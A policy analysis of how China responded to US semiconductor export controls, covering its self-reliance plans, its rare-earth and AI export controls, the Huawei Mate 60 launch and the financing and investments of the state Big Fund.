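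The plan also departs less from the previous one than its language suggests. The previous plan, which leaders endorsed in October 2020, already made technological self-sufficiency a "strategic pillar". The new plan keeps a section on scientific cooperation with foreigners, including opening Chinese research programmes and facilities to them.

A more detailed plan for the electronics industry followed in September 2026. Its first task for strengthening the industry's foundations is "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", meaning simultaneous progress in design, design software, manufacturing, packaging, equipment and materials. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, told state media that the approach no longer centred on pursuing single technologies and aimed to build an industry "that cannot be easily crippled".

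### What Chinese experts argued about

Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University's School of Government, had advocated the full-chain idea three years earlier, in a 2023 interview that Allen describes. He proposed "fully independent manufacturing", and wanted Chinese factories to start by replacing American machines with Chinese ones where possible, or else with machines from America's allies, and to buy from the United States only as a last resort. Later they would replace the allies' machines too. Lu thought earlier industrial policy had been wrong to pursue technologies one at a time. He wanted the state to connect Chinese companies at every stage of production so that they bought from each other.

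The October rules made that argument much stronger. Before them, a Chinese company could get good at etching while its customers kept buying lithography machines from abroad. Afterwards, a new etching machine for advanced chips was nearly useless unless Chinese firms could supply everything else as well. No public evidence shows that officials took the idea from Lu, and they had talked about managing the whole "innovation chain" for some time. Still, the specific design of the American controls, and not just American hostility in general, seems to have affected what Chinese planners wanted.

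Chinese diplomats argued against the controls by saying that pressure would backfire. In 2023 the foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned his Japanese counterpart that "the blockade will only further stimulate China's determination for independence and self-development." He was trying to talk Japan out of joining the controls, so he would have said this whether or not it was true. Critics of export controls who quote Chinese officials should take that motive into account.

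Open opposition to self-reliance as a goal is hard to find after October 2022, but people still disagreed about how to achieve it, as Wei Shaojun's 2023 speeches show. Lu was willing to keep buying from Japan and the Netherlands for a while, a concession to the limits of Chinese factories. State media also allow some frankness about these weaknesses. Zhang told People's Daily Online that lithography machines, design software and high-end materials remained weak points, and that many Chinese alternatives existed but performed worse.

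### China's own export controls

Beijing also learned to use its own chokepoints. In 2023 Allen thought it was refraining from cutting off supplies of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, because doing so would do China more harm than good. China mined more than 60 percent of the world's supply and refined more than 80 percent. But other countries knew how to mine and refine rare earths too, and had started looking for alternatives when China restricted sales to Japan in 2010.

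The restraint soon weakened. In July 2023 the commerce ministry announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened the chip controls. In April 2025 it imposed licences on seven rare earths in response to American tariffs. That October it claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States had claimed authority over foreign chips made with American technology.

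Washington had just extended the Entity List to companies owned by organisations already on it. In November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government suspended its latest measure. This was useful to advocates of self-reliance, because a few weeks of threatening America's magnet supply had apparently persuaded Washington to withdraw a restriction, which years of buying American chips had not done.

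In October 2026 the commerce ministry went further and proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them online, and that it exempted technology already made public. The ministry said one of its reasons was to prevent misuse. China had begun to guard technology in which it was strong, something it could hardly have done in 2018. More such measures are likely, since the Congressional Research Service, in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), finds that the government is expanding its powers over exports, investment and supply chains under the new plan.

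### Did the controls change who prevailed in Beijing?

Beijing's response was partly a continuation of earlier policy and partly new. Xi's language and the main planning goals followed a course already visible in 2020. But retaliation became harsher within months of the rules, and the reported order to telecoms operators extended to all foreign suppliers.

The changes in personnel and institutions included a new commission, a new chief for chip policy and a dominant role for Huawei. Planning for the commission began in 2018 and Huawei's rise began in 2019, so the controls started neither, though they may have sped up the commission's creation and expanded Huawei's role.

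By October 2022, few integrationists were left in the Chinese government, but many remained in business. Segal had noticed in 2021 that some of them already had a commercial reason to buy from Chinese suppliers, and the October controls gave more of them that reason. This is probably the controls' largest political effect.

There is little evidence on what happens when pressure eases. When Washington approved the sale of one of Nvidia's better AI chips, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing's suspension of its rare-earth rules shows that it will trade concessions, but four months later it adopted the new five-year plan, which still centred on self-reliance. Neither episode was a good test of easing, because most of the American controls stayed in place. Overall, the October rules seem to have changed the behaviour of Chinese companies and Beijing's willingness to retaliate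 more than they changed who was in charge.

### Did the controls slow Chinese chipmaking or speed it up?

The industrial effect is a separate question, since a policy could strengthen the nationalists and still keep advanced chips out of China. Researchers at the same Washington think tank disagree about that effect.

Sujai Shivakumar and two colleagues argue in the CSIS article on localisation that the controls achieved what decades of Chinese industrial policy had not. Their best evidence is Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market, which was only about 10 to 15 percent before the controls, despite state support since 2014. It reached 25 percent by 2024 and 35 percent by 2025, above the Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent. In 2023 industry executives had told Allen that Chinese toolmakers would struggle to reach even 5 percent of the market at the 28-nanometre node within three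 years. One of those toolmakers, Naura, now reportedly supplies 60 percent of certain types of furnace for SMIC's 28-nanometre production. Furnaces are only one category of machine, but the executives seem to have underestimated their Chinese competitors.

The article's figures for AI chips show a similar trend. The market research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, and at least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each. But market share is a poor measure of progress here, because when a government bans the best foreign product, domestic suppliers' share rises even if their own products have not improved. The equipment figures are more persuasive because foreign companies could still sell China most machines for older nodes, but Chinese factories increasingly chose local ones.

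The article also reports that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 "following" the controls, but this figure does not support any conclusion about them, because the rules appeared more than nine months into that year.

Made in China 2025 called for Chinese suppliers to meet 70 percent of the country's chip demand by the end of 2025, but chips made in China met about 30 percent. (Caixin's figure of about 50 percent probably counts chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make.) Supporters of the controls can cite this shortfall, but it helps their case less than it seems to, because the target was never realistic, the controls were in place for only the last three of the plan's ten years, and most of the chips China imports are ordinary ones that the rules do not cover.

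Sales and export figures do not settle the question either. People's Daily Online reports that Chinese chip sales grew by 20.2 percent in 2025, to 1.73 trillion yuan, and that exports passed $200 billion for the first time. After Apple dropped a planned order from the Chinese memory maker YMTC, Allen expected Chinese chipmakers to lose foreign customers, and with them the discipline of competing abroad. The growth in exports suggests he was too pessimistic about the industry as a whole. But export statistics normally include chips from foreign-owned plants in China, and his argument was mainly about advanced chips.

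The case for the controls is much stronger for the most advanced technology, which was their target. SMIC had already made a 7-nanometre chip by July 2022, and Shivakumar and his colleagues, who are critics of relying on controls, accept that the restrictions on machines have effectively kept China from going beyond that node in the near term and that the controls slowed the deployment of large AI models. Three people with knowledge of China's secret lithography project, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' success, told Reuters that export restrictions had delayed self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

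The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. The controls seem to have helped Chinese suppliers take over the market for older chips and machines, while holding back the most advanced production. Which effect matters more depends on how long advanced production is held back, and that depends heavily on China's progress in extreme ultraviolet lithography. Reuters' sources say engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at ASML, finished a prototype machine in early 2025. It produces extreme ultraviolet light but had made no working chips by that December. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, but its engineers had no finished machine to copy, as those in Shenzhen did.

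## The Huawei Mate 60 and the rhetoric of victory

In August 2023, less than eleven months after the October 2022 export controls, Huawei began selling the Mate 60, a phone with a processor that American officials had tried to stop China from making. State media called the phone proof that the United States had failed. Their campaign was the loudest burst of techno-nationalism since the controls began, but it may have had no influence on policy.

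### The phone and its parts

On 29 August Huawei opened online orders for the Mate 60 Pro without a launch event or advance notice. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls, had arrived in Beijing the day before. The phone cost 6,999 yuan ($960) and sold out within an hour, according to *Netizens excited over Huawei's latest Mate60 series* (2023) in Global Times, a nationalist tabloid backed by the Communist Party. Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but gave no details of the processor. Buyers soon posted tests showing download speeds that matched those of leading 5G phones. Huawei had mostly sold slower 4G models since the US restrictions of 2020, so it had apparently found a new source of advanced chips.

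TechInsights, which had identified SMIC's 7-nanometre bitcoin chip a year earlier, took the phone apart. Its analysts found that the smallest features on the processor were more closely spaced than those in SMIC's 14-nanometre chips but less closely spaced than those in other companies' 5-nanometre chips. They concluded that SMIC had made the processor with its second 7-nanometre process, known as N+2, without extreme ultraviolet lithography.

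SMIC reportedly managed this by using an older kind of machine to expose the same layer of the chip several times, because the pattern was too fine for the machine to print in one pass. Extra passes take time and introduce errors, so fewer chips on each wafer work. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* cites industry sources who put SMIC's share of working chips at about half. TSMC had reached 76 percent in its early 7-nanometre production in 2017. A source in The China Project's *Huawei's latest smartphone defies U.S. export restrictions* cited industry rumours of less than 10 percent, with the Chinese state paying for the waste.

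Chinese firms made nearly all the other parts, according to DW's *“中国芯”真的要“遥遥领先”？* (2023), whose title asks whether Chinese chips will really be "far, far ahead". The exception was the memory, which came from SK Hynix of South Korea. The company said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the American sanctions and was investigating how Huawei had obtained the memory chips.

The Chinese processor depended on foreign technology too. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely designed it with pirated American software. They also said China's toolmakers together could produce fewer than a tenth of the types of advanced machine a 7-nanometre factory needs. SMIC had bought much of its equipment legally, because an American rule was badly worded. From December 2020 the Commerce Department by default refused licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres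 or below. But nearly all the machines that make such chips can also make older ones. Suppliers pointed this out in their licence applications, which the department often approved.

Huawei and SMIC had therefore done something difficult, but mostly with foreign machines. The phone showed that the American controls had gaps, but it revealed much less about whether China could do without foreign suppliers.

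### Who claimed victory

Global Times made the boldest claim, declaring in an editorial that Huawei's return after three years of "forced silence" was "enough to prove that the U.S.'s extreme suppression has failed", according to a Bloomberg report that SupplyChainBrain republished. It added that the phone foreshadowed how the whole technology war would end. But it also conceded that the United States still led in advanced technology, as Asia Business Daily's *China's Huawei 'Surprise Launch' Smartphone* noted. It ended by welcoming any relief from the controls and a return to earlier trade, in which each country could use its comparative advantages. This is an argument for economic integration, which a committed advocate of self-reliance would be unlikely to make.

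Other state publications were more careful. China Daily's *Huawei smartphone thumbs nose at US sanctions* (2023) called the sanctions ineffective, but said it "may be too early" to treat the phone as proof that China could keep making such products. In *Busting blockades*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2023) admitted that the processor was equivalent to the one in Apple's 2018 iPhone. Both publications write mainly for foreigners, who could easily check such claims.

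State television joked that Raimondo's sanctions had made her Huawei's best saleswoman. The Independent's *China uses bizarre memes of US commerce boss to plug new phone* describes an altered CCTV video in which she boasts that no commerce secretary has been tougher on China, then appears to pose with the phone. An account affiliated with a state TV station also posted a photograph of her on Weibo, watermarked as taken with a Mate 60 Pro. The topic drew more than 200 million views. In *Domestic tech powers latest Huawei phone*, a China Daily commentary, Zhang (2023) wrote that people spreading the hashtag were angry with the American government and had nothing against Raimondo.

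"Far, far ahead" (遥遥领先) was originally Huawei's own slogan. The head of its smartphone business used the phrase 14 times in one 2020 presentation comparing Huawei with its competitors. According to Global Voices (2023), the company flooded social media in September 2023 with advertisements that used the phrase as a hashtag. It still kept quiet about where the Mate 60's processor came from.

Some ordinary users called the phone the "best souvenir" for Raimondo. Others recalled that China had first flown its J-20 fighter during a visit by the American defence secretary in 2011. Global Times chose these comments, so they are poor evidence of what most people thought. Buyers were certainly keen. Huawei sold 1.6 million Mate 60 Pros in the first six weeks, Lim (2024), in *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips*, reported. That was a strong start for an expensive phone from a company whose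 shipments had fallen from 241 million in 2019 to about 26 million in 2022, by the estimates in TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. (The 2019 figure includes Honor, a brand that Huawei later sold.)

Some people in China were unimpressed. Global Voices reported that one user's account on the social network Xiaohongshu was unusable for a month after he complained that his phone overheated. Censors also removed a Chinese digital security company's report showing that police software could extract data from more than 300 apps on a Mate 60 in three steps. Internet users joked that Huawei was certainly far ahead in surveillance. These complaints were about the product and privacy, and none of them questioned the policy of self-reliance. But if users could not safely complain about overheating, an integrationist had little reason to try a more serious criticism.

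The foreign ministry did not gloat. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 September about an American investigation into the chip, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that sanctions would "only strengthen China's resolve and capability to seek self-reliance", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 8, 2023*. Asked at her 20 September press conference whether Huawei had timed the sale to embarrass Raimondo, she said launch dates were "the company's own decision" and repeated her warning that pressure would backfire. Qin Gang had given Japan the same warning months before the phone's release.

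### Was the date a deliberate snub?

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, called the launch an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo". Jordan Schneider quoted him approvingly in ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023), arguing that state media would never have boasted about the phone if Beijing had disapproved of the launch or worried about upsetting relations with Washington. His argument shows that the authorities were happy to exploit the launch afterwards, which they could have done without choosing the date.

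Huawei's change of schedule is better evidence. DW reported that the company had planned to present the phones on 12 September, while industry observers told Global Times that the launch had been planned for the middle or second half of the month. Huawei therefore brought the first sales forward by at least two weeks, to a day when Raimondo was in China. It also seems to have liked symbolic dates. TechNode's *Huawei enters phone sales war with Oppo and Xiaomi* (2023) noted that Huawei held its autumn launch event on 25 September, the anniversary of its finance chief Meng Wanzhou's return from house arrest in Canada, where she had fought extradition to the United States.

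Huawei also had a commercial reason to hurry, because Apple was about to unveil a new iPhone on 12 September and an early sale would get Huawei attention first. Huawei's press office gave a third explanation in Asia Business Daily's *The Gong Launched by Huawei*, saying that total shipments of Mate phones had reached 100 million that day and that nobody could have predicted the exact date. This is weak, because a company can choose when to celebrate a round number. The newspaper's Beijing correspondent found the political explanation more persuasive.

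Huawei very probably had Raimondo in mind, but it had its own grievance against her department and didn't need instructions from the government. Nobody has produced evidence that it received any. An insult planned by the government would also have been at odds with the work of China's commerce minister, who met Raimondo for four hours that week and agreed to set up new channels for discussing trade, though Beijing may have thought it could do both.

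### Did the celebration change policy?

The important decisions to back Huawei came before the public had the Mate 60 to celebrate. According to CSIS, the government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two Chinese toolmakers at the centre of a new self-reliance drive in March 2023, five months before the phone went on sale. Huawei effectively led the group. SMIC had been working on the N+2 process since at least early 2020.

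The government was preparing a third round of the Big Fund when the phone came out, and Schneider thought Huawei might have rushed the release partly to persuade officials to keep investing in the most advanced chips. If so, this had little immediate effect. In late September DW cited a Financial Times report that Beijing had recently approved the new round but was struggling to raise about 300 billion yuan ($41 billion), because local governments were short of money and had become more cautious. On 18 September the government did increase tax relief for chip companies' research, but officials had probably been preparing that before the phone appeared.

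The celebration could have harmed the self-reliance campaign. Ben Thompson, an American technology analyst whom Schneider quotes, argued that China would become independent only by going back to older, entirely Chinese lithography machines and slowly improving them. Leaders who saw a 7-nanometre phone chip made on imported machines might conclude that they could skip this tedious work. Huawei and SMIC had an obvious interest in the quicker route, because the profits are in advanced chips. There is little sign that leaders were persuaded. The Financial Times' sources expected the new round of the fund to go mainly to chipmaking equipment, whereas earlier rounds had concentrated on factories.

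One possible exception is the treatment of iPhones. About a week after the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that central government agencies had told staff not to use iPhones or other foreign phones for work or bring them to the office. The foreign ministry replied that China had issued no law, regulation or policy document against buying or using them, according to DW's *China denies reports of ban on iPhones* (2023). Agencies could still have given informal instructions. A good Chinese alternative would have made that easier, but the Journal described the restrictions as the latest step in an existing campaign to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Even if the launch contributed, the restrictions would have owed more to the phone itself than to the boasting.

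Over time, repeated claims of victory could still make it embarrassing for leaders to accept a compromise, or for officials to admit that Chinese machines remain inferior. But in the weeks after the launch, state media were mainly celebrating a course the government had already chosen.

### The reaction in Washington

The boasting had a clearer effect in Washington. Jake Sullivan declined to comment on the chip until he knew more, but said the United States should keep to its "small yard, high fence" approach of strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. Republicans in Congress did not wait for details, and on 6 September Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, called for an end to all American technology exports to Huawei and SMIC.

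A week later Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and later secretary of state, wrote to Raimondo to complain that the sale was "conspicuously timed" with her visit and that Chinese state media had mocked her as a saleswoman for the phone (Rubio 2023). He wanted her department to revoke every remaining licence for sales to Huawei, to cut SMIC off from foreign-made equipment containing American technology, and to put Huawei's other main Chinese suppliers on the Entity List. He had already called for tougher rules on SMIC before the phone appeared, so the mockery gave him a better argument for a position he already held.

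In September Raimondo said she was upset by the timing, but had seen "no evidence" that China could make such chips at scale (CSIS, *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*). On 4 October she told a Senate committee that reports of the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that her department needed "different tools" (Lim 2023). By April 2024 she was telling CBS News that the phone showed the controls were working, because its chip was "years behind" American ones (quoted in Manners 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*).

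The phone's effect on American rules is unclear. Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, but the revision closed a gap that Nvidia had been using since before the Mate 60 went on sale. The link to a later step is stronger. In April 2024 the Financial Times reported that China's progress was prompting the Biden administration to press the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to stop servicing chipmaking machines in Chinese factories. Schneider had warned of a response like this, recalling that reports of SMIC's first 7-nanometre chip, which the company had tried to keep quiet, had helped to push through the October 2022 controls. The Mate 60's chip was likely to provoke a stronger reaction because state media advertised it to the world.

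American analysts drew opposite conclusions from the phone. Hudson Institute's *Mate 60 Pro Proves American Export Bans Are Working* argued that SMIC had made its 7-nanometre progress by copying TSMC, and that Huawei had stockpiled foreign chips before the bans took effect. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, concluded that American restrictions had made Huawei a more robust competitor and reduced American companies' sales to it by $33 billion between 2021 and 2024. CSIS was more careful in 2023, arguing that the phone proved the controls had not achieved everything their designers wanted, but not that they were useless.

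### The phones that followed

The Mate 60 was a successful commercial comeback for Huawei. Many experts suspected it was a one-off, because they doubted that SMIC could make its chip in large numbers. Huawei's next flagship phone, the Pura 70, made that look unlikely in April 2024. It also had an SMIC-made processor, the Kirin 9010, and it sold out within two days. According to the market research firm Canalys, Huawei shipped 11.7 million phones in China in the first quarter of that year, mostly earlier models. That was 70 percent more than a year before and put Huawei at or near the top of the market. Apple's shipments fell by a quarter to 10 million.

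But the manufacturing had not advanced much. TechInsights concluded with "high confidence" that SMIC had made the Kirin 9010 with the same N+2 process. In *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced*, Sohail attributed the absence of a 5-nanometre chip to a lack of advanced machinery. TSMC and Samsung were already making 3-nanometre chips when the Mate 60 came out, so Huawei's slogan about being far ahead was not true of the processor in either phone.

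People close to China's secret lithography project still described lithography as a weakness in 2025, as did Zhang Xiaorong in state media in 2026. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the claim that American pressure had failed.

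## The state chip funds

In May 2024 the Chinese government set up the third phase of the Big Fund with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two phases combined. If the October 2022 controls made Beijing spend more on chips, this phase should include some of the extra money. Pan's *China doubles down on semiconductor self-sufficiency drive* described the fund's size as part of a "whole nation" effort to overcome the American restrictions. But the government had set up the first phase in 2014 and the second in 2019, so a third was due in 2024 with or without the controls.

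### How the fund works

The Big Fund is a state-owned company that buys shares in other companies. Zou's report on its newest shareholders, *商业银行首度亮相!六大行出资1140亿元入股大基金三期*, cites the industry ministry's explanation that the fund was created because chipmaking needs large, risky investments and Chinese companies had trouble financing them. Caixin's *Another ‘Big Fund’ Honcho Under Corruption Probe* (2022) lists the finance ministry, the state-owned China Development Bank, China Tobacco and China Mobile among the founding shareholders.

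The Big Fund buys shares in companies, usually a minority stake, and can sell them later, whereas a government that pays a subsidy does not expect the money back. For example, the fund and four other investors owned 49 percent of an SMIC subsidiary that makes chips in Beijing. In June 2026 SMIC bought them out with 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The fund thereby exchanged its stake in an unlisted subsidiary for shares that it can eventually sell on the stock market.

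It has been selling other holdings because its earlier phases have reached the stage of cashing in their investments, according to Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026). Digital Today's *China forms semiconductor alliance as Alibaba, CXMT join launch of huge fund* reports that by June 2026 the fund had raised at least 10 billion yuan that year from such sales.

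In practice, these investments differ less from subsidies than they seem to. If a state investor accepts more risk or lower returns than a private one would, part of its money is a gift. Official guidance translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says government investment funds should use "market-oriented methods" while also serving national strategies, and those aims can conflict. According to *China in Transition*, a series from the Japanese research institute RIETI, many Chinese state funds also attract private partners by promising to repay them first, plus an agreed return, so the state takes the first losses.

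The fund's board sets the strategy and approves large projects. A separate management company, Sino IC Capital, finds the investments and carries out the deals. China Development Bank set up the company in 2014 and was to own 45 percent of it. A small group of officials and state financiers has therefore decided where most of the money goes. Outsiders learn little about the group's reasons, since the fund does not even have a website.

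### Was the third phase larger than expected?

The first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan and the second raised 204.1 billion, 47 percent more. The same percentage increase would have given the third phase about 300 billion yuan. It raised about 344 billion, around 15 percent more than that, and a critic of the export controls could attribute the extra 44 billion yuan to them.

Two earlier phases give only one growth rate, though, which is not enough to establish a trend. The result also depends on how growth is measured. By Zou's figures, the first phase registered with only 98.7 billion yuan and raised the rest later. The third phase's 344 billion yuan is also a registration figure, so comparing capital at registration is arguably fairer, and on that basis the third phase was smaller than expected.

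| If phase three had repeated | Expected size | The actual fund was |
|---|---|---|
| the percentage growth in money raised | 300 billion yuan | 15 percent larger |
| the increase in yuan raised | 270 billion yuan | 28 percent larger |
| the percentage growth in capital at registration | 422 billion yuan | 19 percent smaller |

A deeper problem with the comparison is that American pressure may already have enlarged the second phase, which came in October 2019, after the ban on ZTE and five months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. Even if the third phase only kept up the same growth, it could still owe much to that pressure, though not to the October 2022 controls in particular.

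TechNode's *China to boost chip industry with RMB 300 billion fund* (2023) put the government's target in September 2023 at about 300 billion yuan, which was close to the first estimate. The total grew by 44 billion yuan over the next eight months, during which Washington tightened its controls, the Mate 60 sold well, and a new rule made it cheaper for Chinese banks to invest in such funds. Lim's *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (2024) reported that Linghao Bao, an analyst at Trivium China, thought the fund's size suggested Beijing had become more confident of making progress. If he is right, some of the increase was a response to success rather than fear.

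Other governments were also spending heavily. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered about $53 billion in incentives, and Japan, Germany, South Korea and India had their own programmes. Beijing might have wanted a bigger fund to match them even without the US export controls.

The third phase's record total also need not mean record annual spending. The phase is to last 15 years, according to All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*, and some of its biggest shareholders have ten years to pay. If all shareholders took that long, the fund would receive about 34 billion yuan a year. The second phase's capital, spread over the five years before the third began, comes to about 41 billion a year. Shareholders in the third phase may, however, pay faster than they have to.

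### Who pays

The finance ministry held more than a quarter of the fund in 2022, according to TechNode's *Why is China investigating the state-backed semiconductor Big Fund* (2022). Taipei Times reported that the ministry's share of the third phase is about 17 percent, or 60 billion yuan. Reuters' sources had given the same sum in September 2023, so the ministry apparently paid for none of the later increase in that phase's size.

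The biggest change is the addition of six state-owned commercial banks, none of which had invested in the first two phases. Together they promised 114 billion yuan, a third of the total. The four largest will pay 21.5 billion yuan each, Bank of Communications 20 billion and Postal Savings Bank 8 billion. The banks will use their own funds and pay within ten years, according to Liu and Ma (2024), in *Six banks to invest in big way in IC fund*.

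People in the industry told Zou that a change in banking rules had probably helped. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and the amount required depends on the value of each asset multiplied by a risk weight. In January 2024 regulators lowered the weight from 400 percent to 250 percent for shares that a bank buys for policy reasons with the State Council's special approval, so banks now need less capital to hold them. The change was part of a general revision of the capital rules, so regulators may not have had chips in mind.

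The third phase also has fewer local state investors and more central planning, according to Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund III’ Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024). The banks' money could replace contributions from cash-strapped local governments without adding to the central budget. This makes the government's commitment hard to judge. It was willing to tie up a lot of its banks' money for years in a risky industry, but it didn't increase the finance ministry's contribution when it made the fund bigger.

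### The scandal and the debate over subsidies

In the summer of 2022, less than two years before the third phase began, China's anti-corruption agency confirmed that it was investigating at least six current and former executives of the fund and Sino IC Capital. They included Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, who had run Sino IC Capital until 2020, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022). The agency was also investigating Xiao Yaqing, the industry minister. In mid-September, three weeks before the American controls, the authorities detained Ren Kai, a vice president of Sino IC Capital.

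Some observers found the choice of target odd. A commentary in Taipei Times pointed out that the first phase had produced substantial results and backed 23 chip companies, including SMIC. The best-known fiasco of those years was the Wuhan foundry, which closed in 2021 without selling a chip, but that was a city government's project, not the Big Fund's. The fund had its own failures, such as its investment in Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that went through bankruptcy reorganisation.

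Besides the bribery, China's leaders were unhappy that they had spent tens of billions of dollars without getting the breakthroughs they wanted, according to Bloomberg's *Battered by Covid, China Hits Pause on Giant Chip Spending* (January 2023). American sanctions had crippled SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, two of the fund's biggest successes.

Officials were meanwhile arguing about the separate and much larger trillion-yuan package. The Korea Times' *China readying $143 bil. package for its chip firms* (2022) reported that it would run for five years and consist mainly of subsidies and tax credits, according to three sources who spoke to Reuters in December 2022. By January, according to Bloomberg's sources, some officials still wanted incentives on that scale but others no longer did. The sceptics complained that subsidies had achieved little and had encouraged corruption and American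 sanctions. The government was also short of money after fighting Covid, with tax revenue weak and land sales falling. Officials were asking Chinese suppliers of chip materials to cut their prices for domestic customers, which would cost the government nothing. Bloomberg's sources expected the Big Fund to lose its stature.

Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they agree that officials were discussing a package of about 1 trillion yuan. Bloomberg did not claim that Beijing had decided to give up its investment-led approach, and said Beijing might still find the money elsewhere. There is therefore fairly good evidence that officials were debating the approach, but only weak evidence that they had decided to abandon it.

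Sceptical officials in Beijing argued that spending on self-reliance had brought on US sanctions, and that China should therefore spend less. Critics of export controls make the reverse argument, that sanctions lead China to spend more. The officials were still making their case three months after the October controls, so the controls had not ended the dispute over spending.

The fund was dormant for some months after the arrests but resumed investing early in 2023. In March Zhang Xin, an official from the industry ministry, became its president. That year it put about 13 billion yuan into YMTC, which Washington had added to the Entity List in December 2022, and then 14.6 billion into another memory-chip company, Changxin Xinqiao. The authorities approved the fund's third phase within months.

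The controls probably helped the fund recover. YMTC needed money more urgently after it lost American suppliers. The sanctions also weakened the argument that restraint might spare China from them, even if some officials kept making it. But nobody has produced evidence that Beijing would have let the fund die without the controls. The investigators removed executives and left the institution alone. The trillion-yuan plan that stalled consisted mainly of subsidies and tax credits, which, unlike the fund's investments, the government can't sell later, so officials who disliked the plan could still have supported the fund. The timing also doesn't distinguish the effect of the October rules from that of other events in early 2023, such as the Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

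### What the third phase has bought

The third phase began operating on 31 December 2024, and its first 93 billion yuan was for companies that supply chip factories with materials and equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending*, citing Nikkei. By contrast, the first phase had put 60 to 70 percent of its money into chip manufacturing and only about 1 percent each into equipment and materials, TrendForce (2025) reported. The second phase raised the share for equipment and materials to around 10 percent.

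The shift towards equipment fits the American controls well. A chip factory mainly needs money until it can no longer buy foreign machines, and then it needs a Chinese company to make them. But the shift began with the fund's second phase, three years before the October rules. It also has a commercial explanation, since large chipmakers such as SMIC can now raise money on the stock market, while small toolmakers with few sales need an investor willing to wait for returns. Still, the controls' effect is easier to see in what the fund buys than in its size.

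The fund made its first known investment in a company in September 2025, putting 450 million yuan into Piotech Jianke, which is developing machines that bond chips together in stacks. AI chips need memory stacked this way, and the United States had restricted sales of it to China nine months earlier. Piotech Jianke had revenue of only 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37 million, so a private investor might well have stayed away. The fund then invested in Nantong Crystal, which makes pure quartz for photomasks, the plates whose patterns lithography machines project onto wafers. China still imports most of its photomasks.

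TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), drawing on the Chinese industry site ijiwei, sorts the fund's investments disclosed by August 2026 into three groups. The first, equipment and materials, has had the most deals. The second, advanced packaging and licensed circuit designs, has had only two, including an 18 percent stake in a company that makes the bases on which several small chips are joined into one. The third consists of companies that design AI processors and the chips that link them. The fund has backed several technical approaches in this group in case some fail.

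In the two deals for which TrendForce gives a price, the fund paid a total of 750 million yuan, about 0.2 percent of its capital. Other deals may be much bigger, and some may be undisclosed. The fund has also invested outside chips. In January 2025 it and a Shanghai investment company started a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan, and in March 2026 DIGITIMES reported that the Big Fund had backed Galbot in a $362 million deal. Galbot makes humanoid robots, which nobody had cut China off from.

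Three of the world's 20 largest chip toolmakers by sales in 2025 were Chinese, up from one in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Naura rose from eighth place to fifth. The third phase can have contributed little to this growth, because it made its first known investment in a toolmaker only in September 2025. The first phase had invested in Naura, but the company's recent growth is probably due more to demand from Chinese factories that want suppliers Washington cannot cut off.

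### Newer funds and complaints about waste

Other state investors have followed the Big Fund with much smaller sums. Beijing has been calling for "patient capital", meaning investors who will wait many years for a return (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). In July 2026 the state-owned insurer China Life planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a new 5 billion yuan chip fund, according to *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026). TrendForce's *Shanghai IC Fund III Reportedly Expands 11-Fold to RMB 6B* (2026) reported that Shanghai had already enlarged its third city chip fund more than elevenfold, to 6 billion yuan.

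Private companies have also joined in. A fund of 3.91 billion yuan that started in June 2026 belongs mainly to the memory maker CXMT and a trust company from Guangdong, according to Anadolu Agency's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. A Shanghai city fund, an affiliate of the internet company Alibaba and the toolmaker AMEC hold smaller stakes. Alibaba's part is only about 400 million yuan, but the company would have had little reason to finance Chinese chipmakers when it could buy the best foreign chips.

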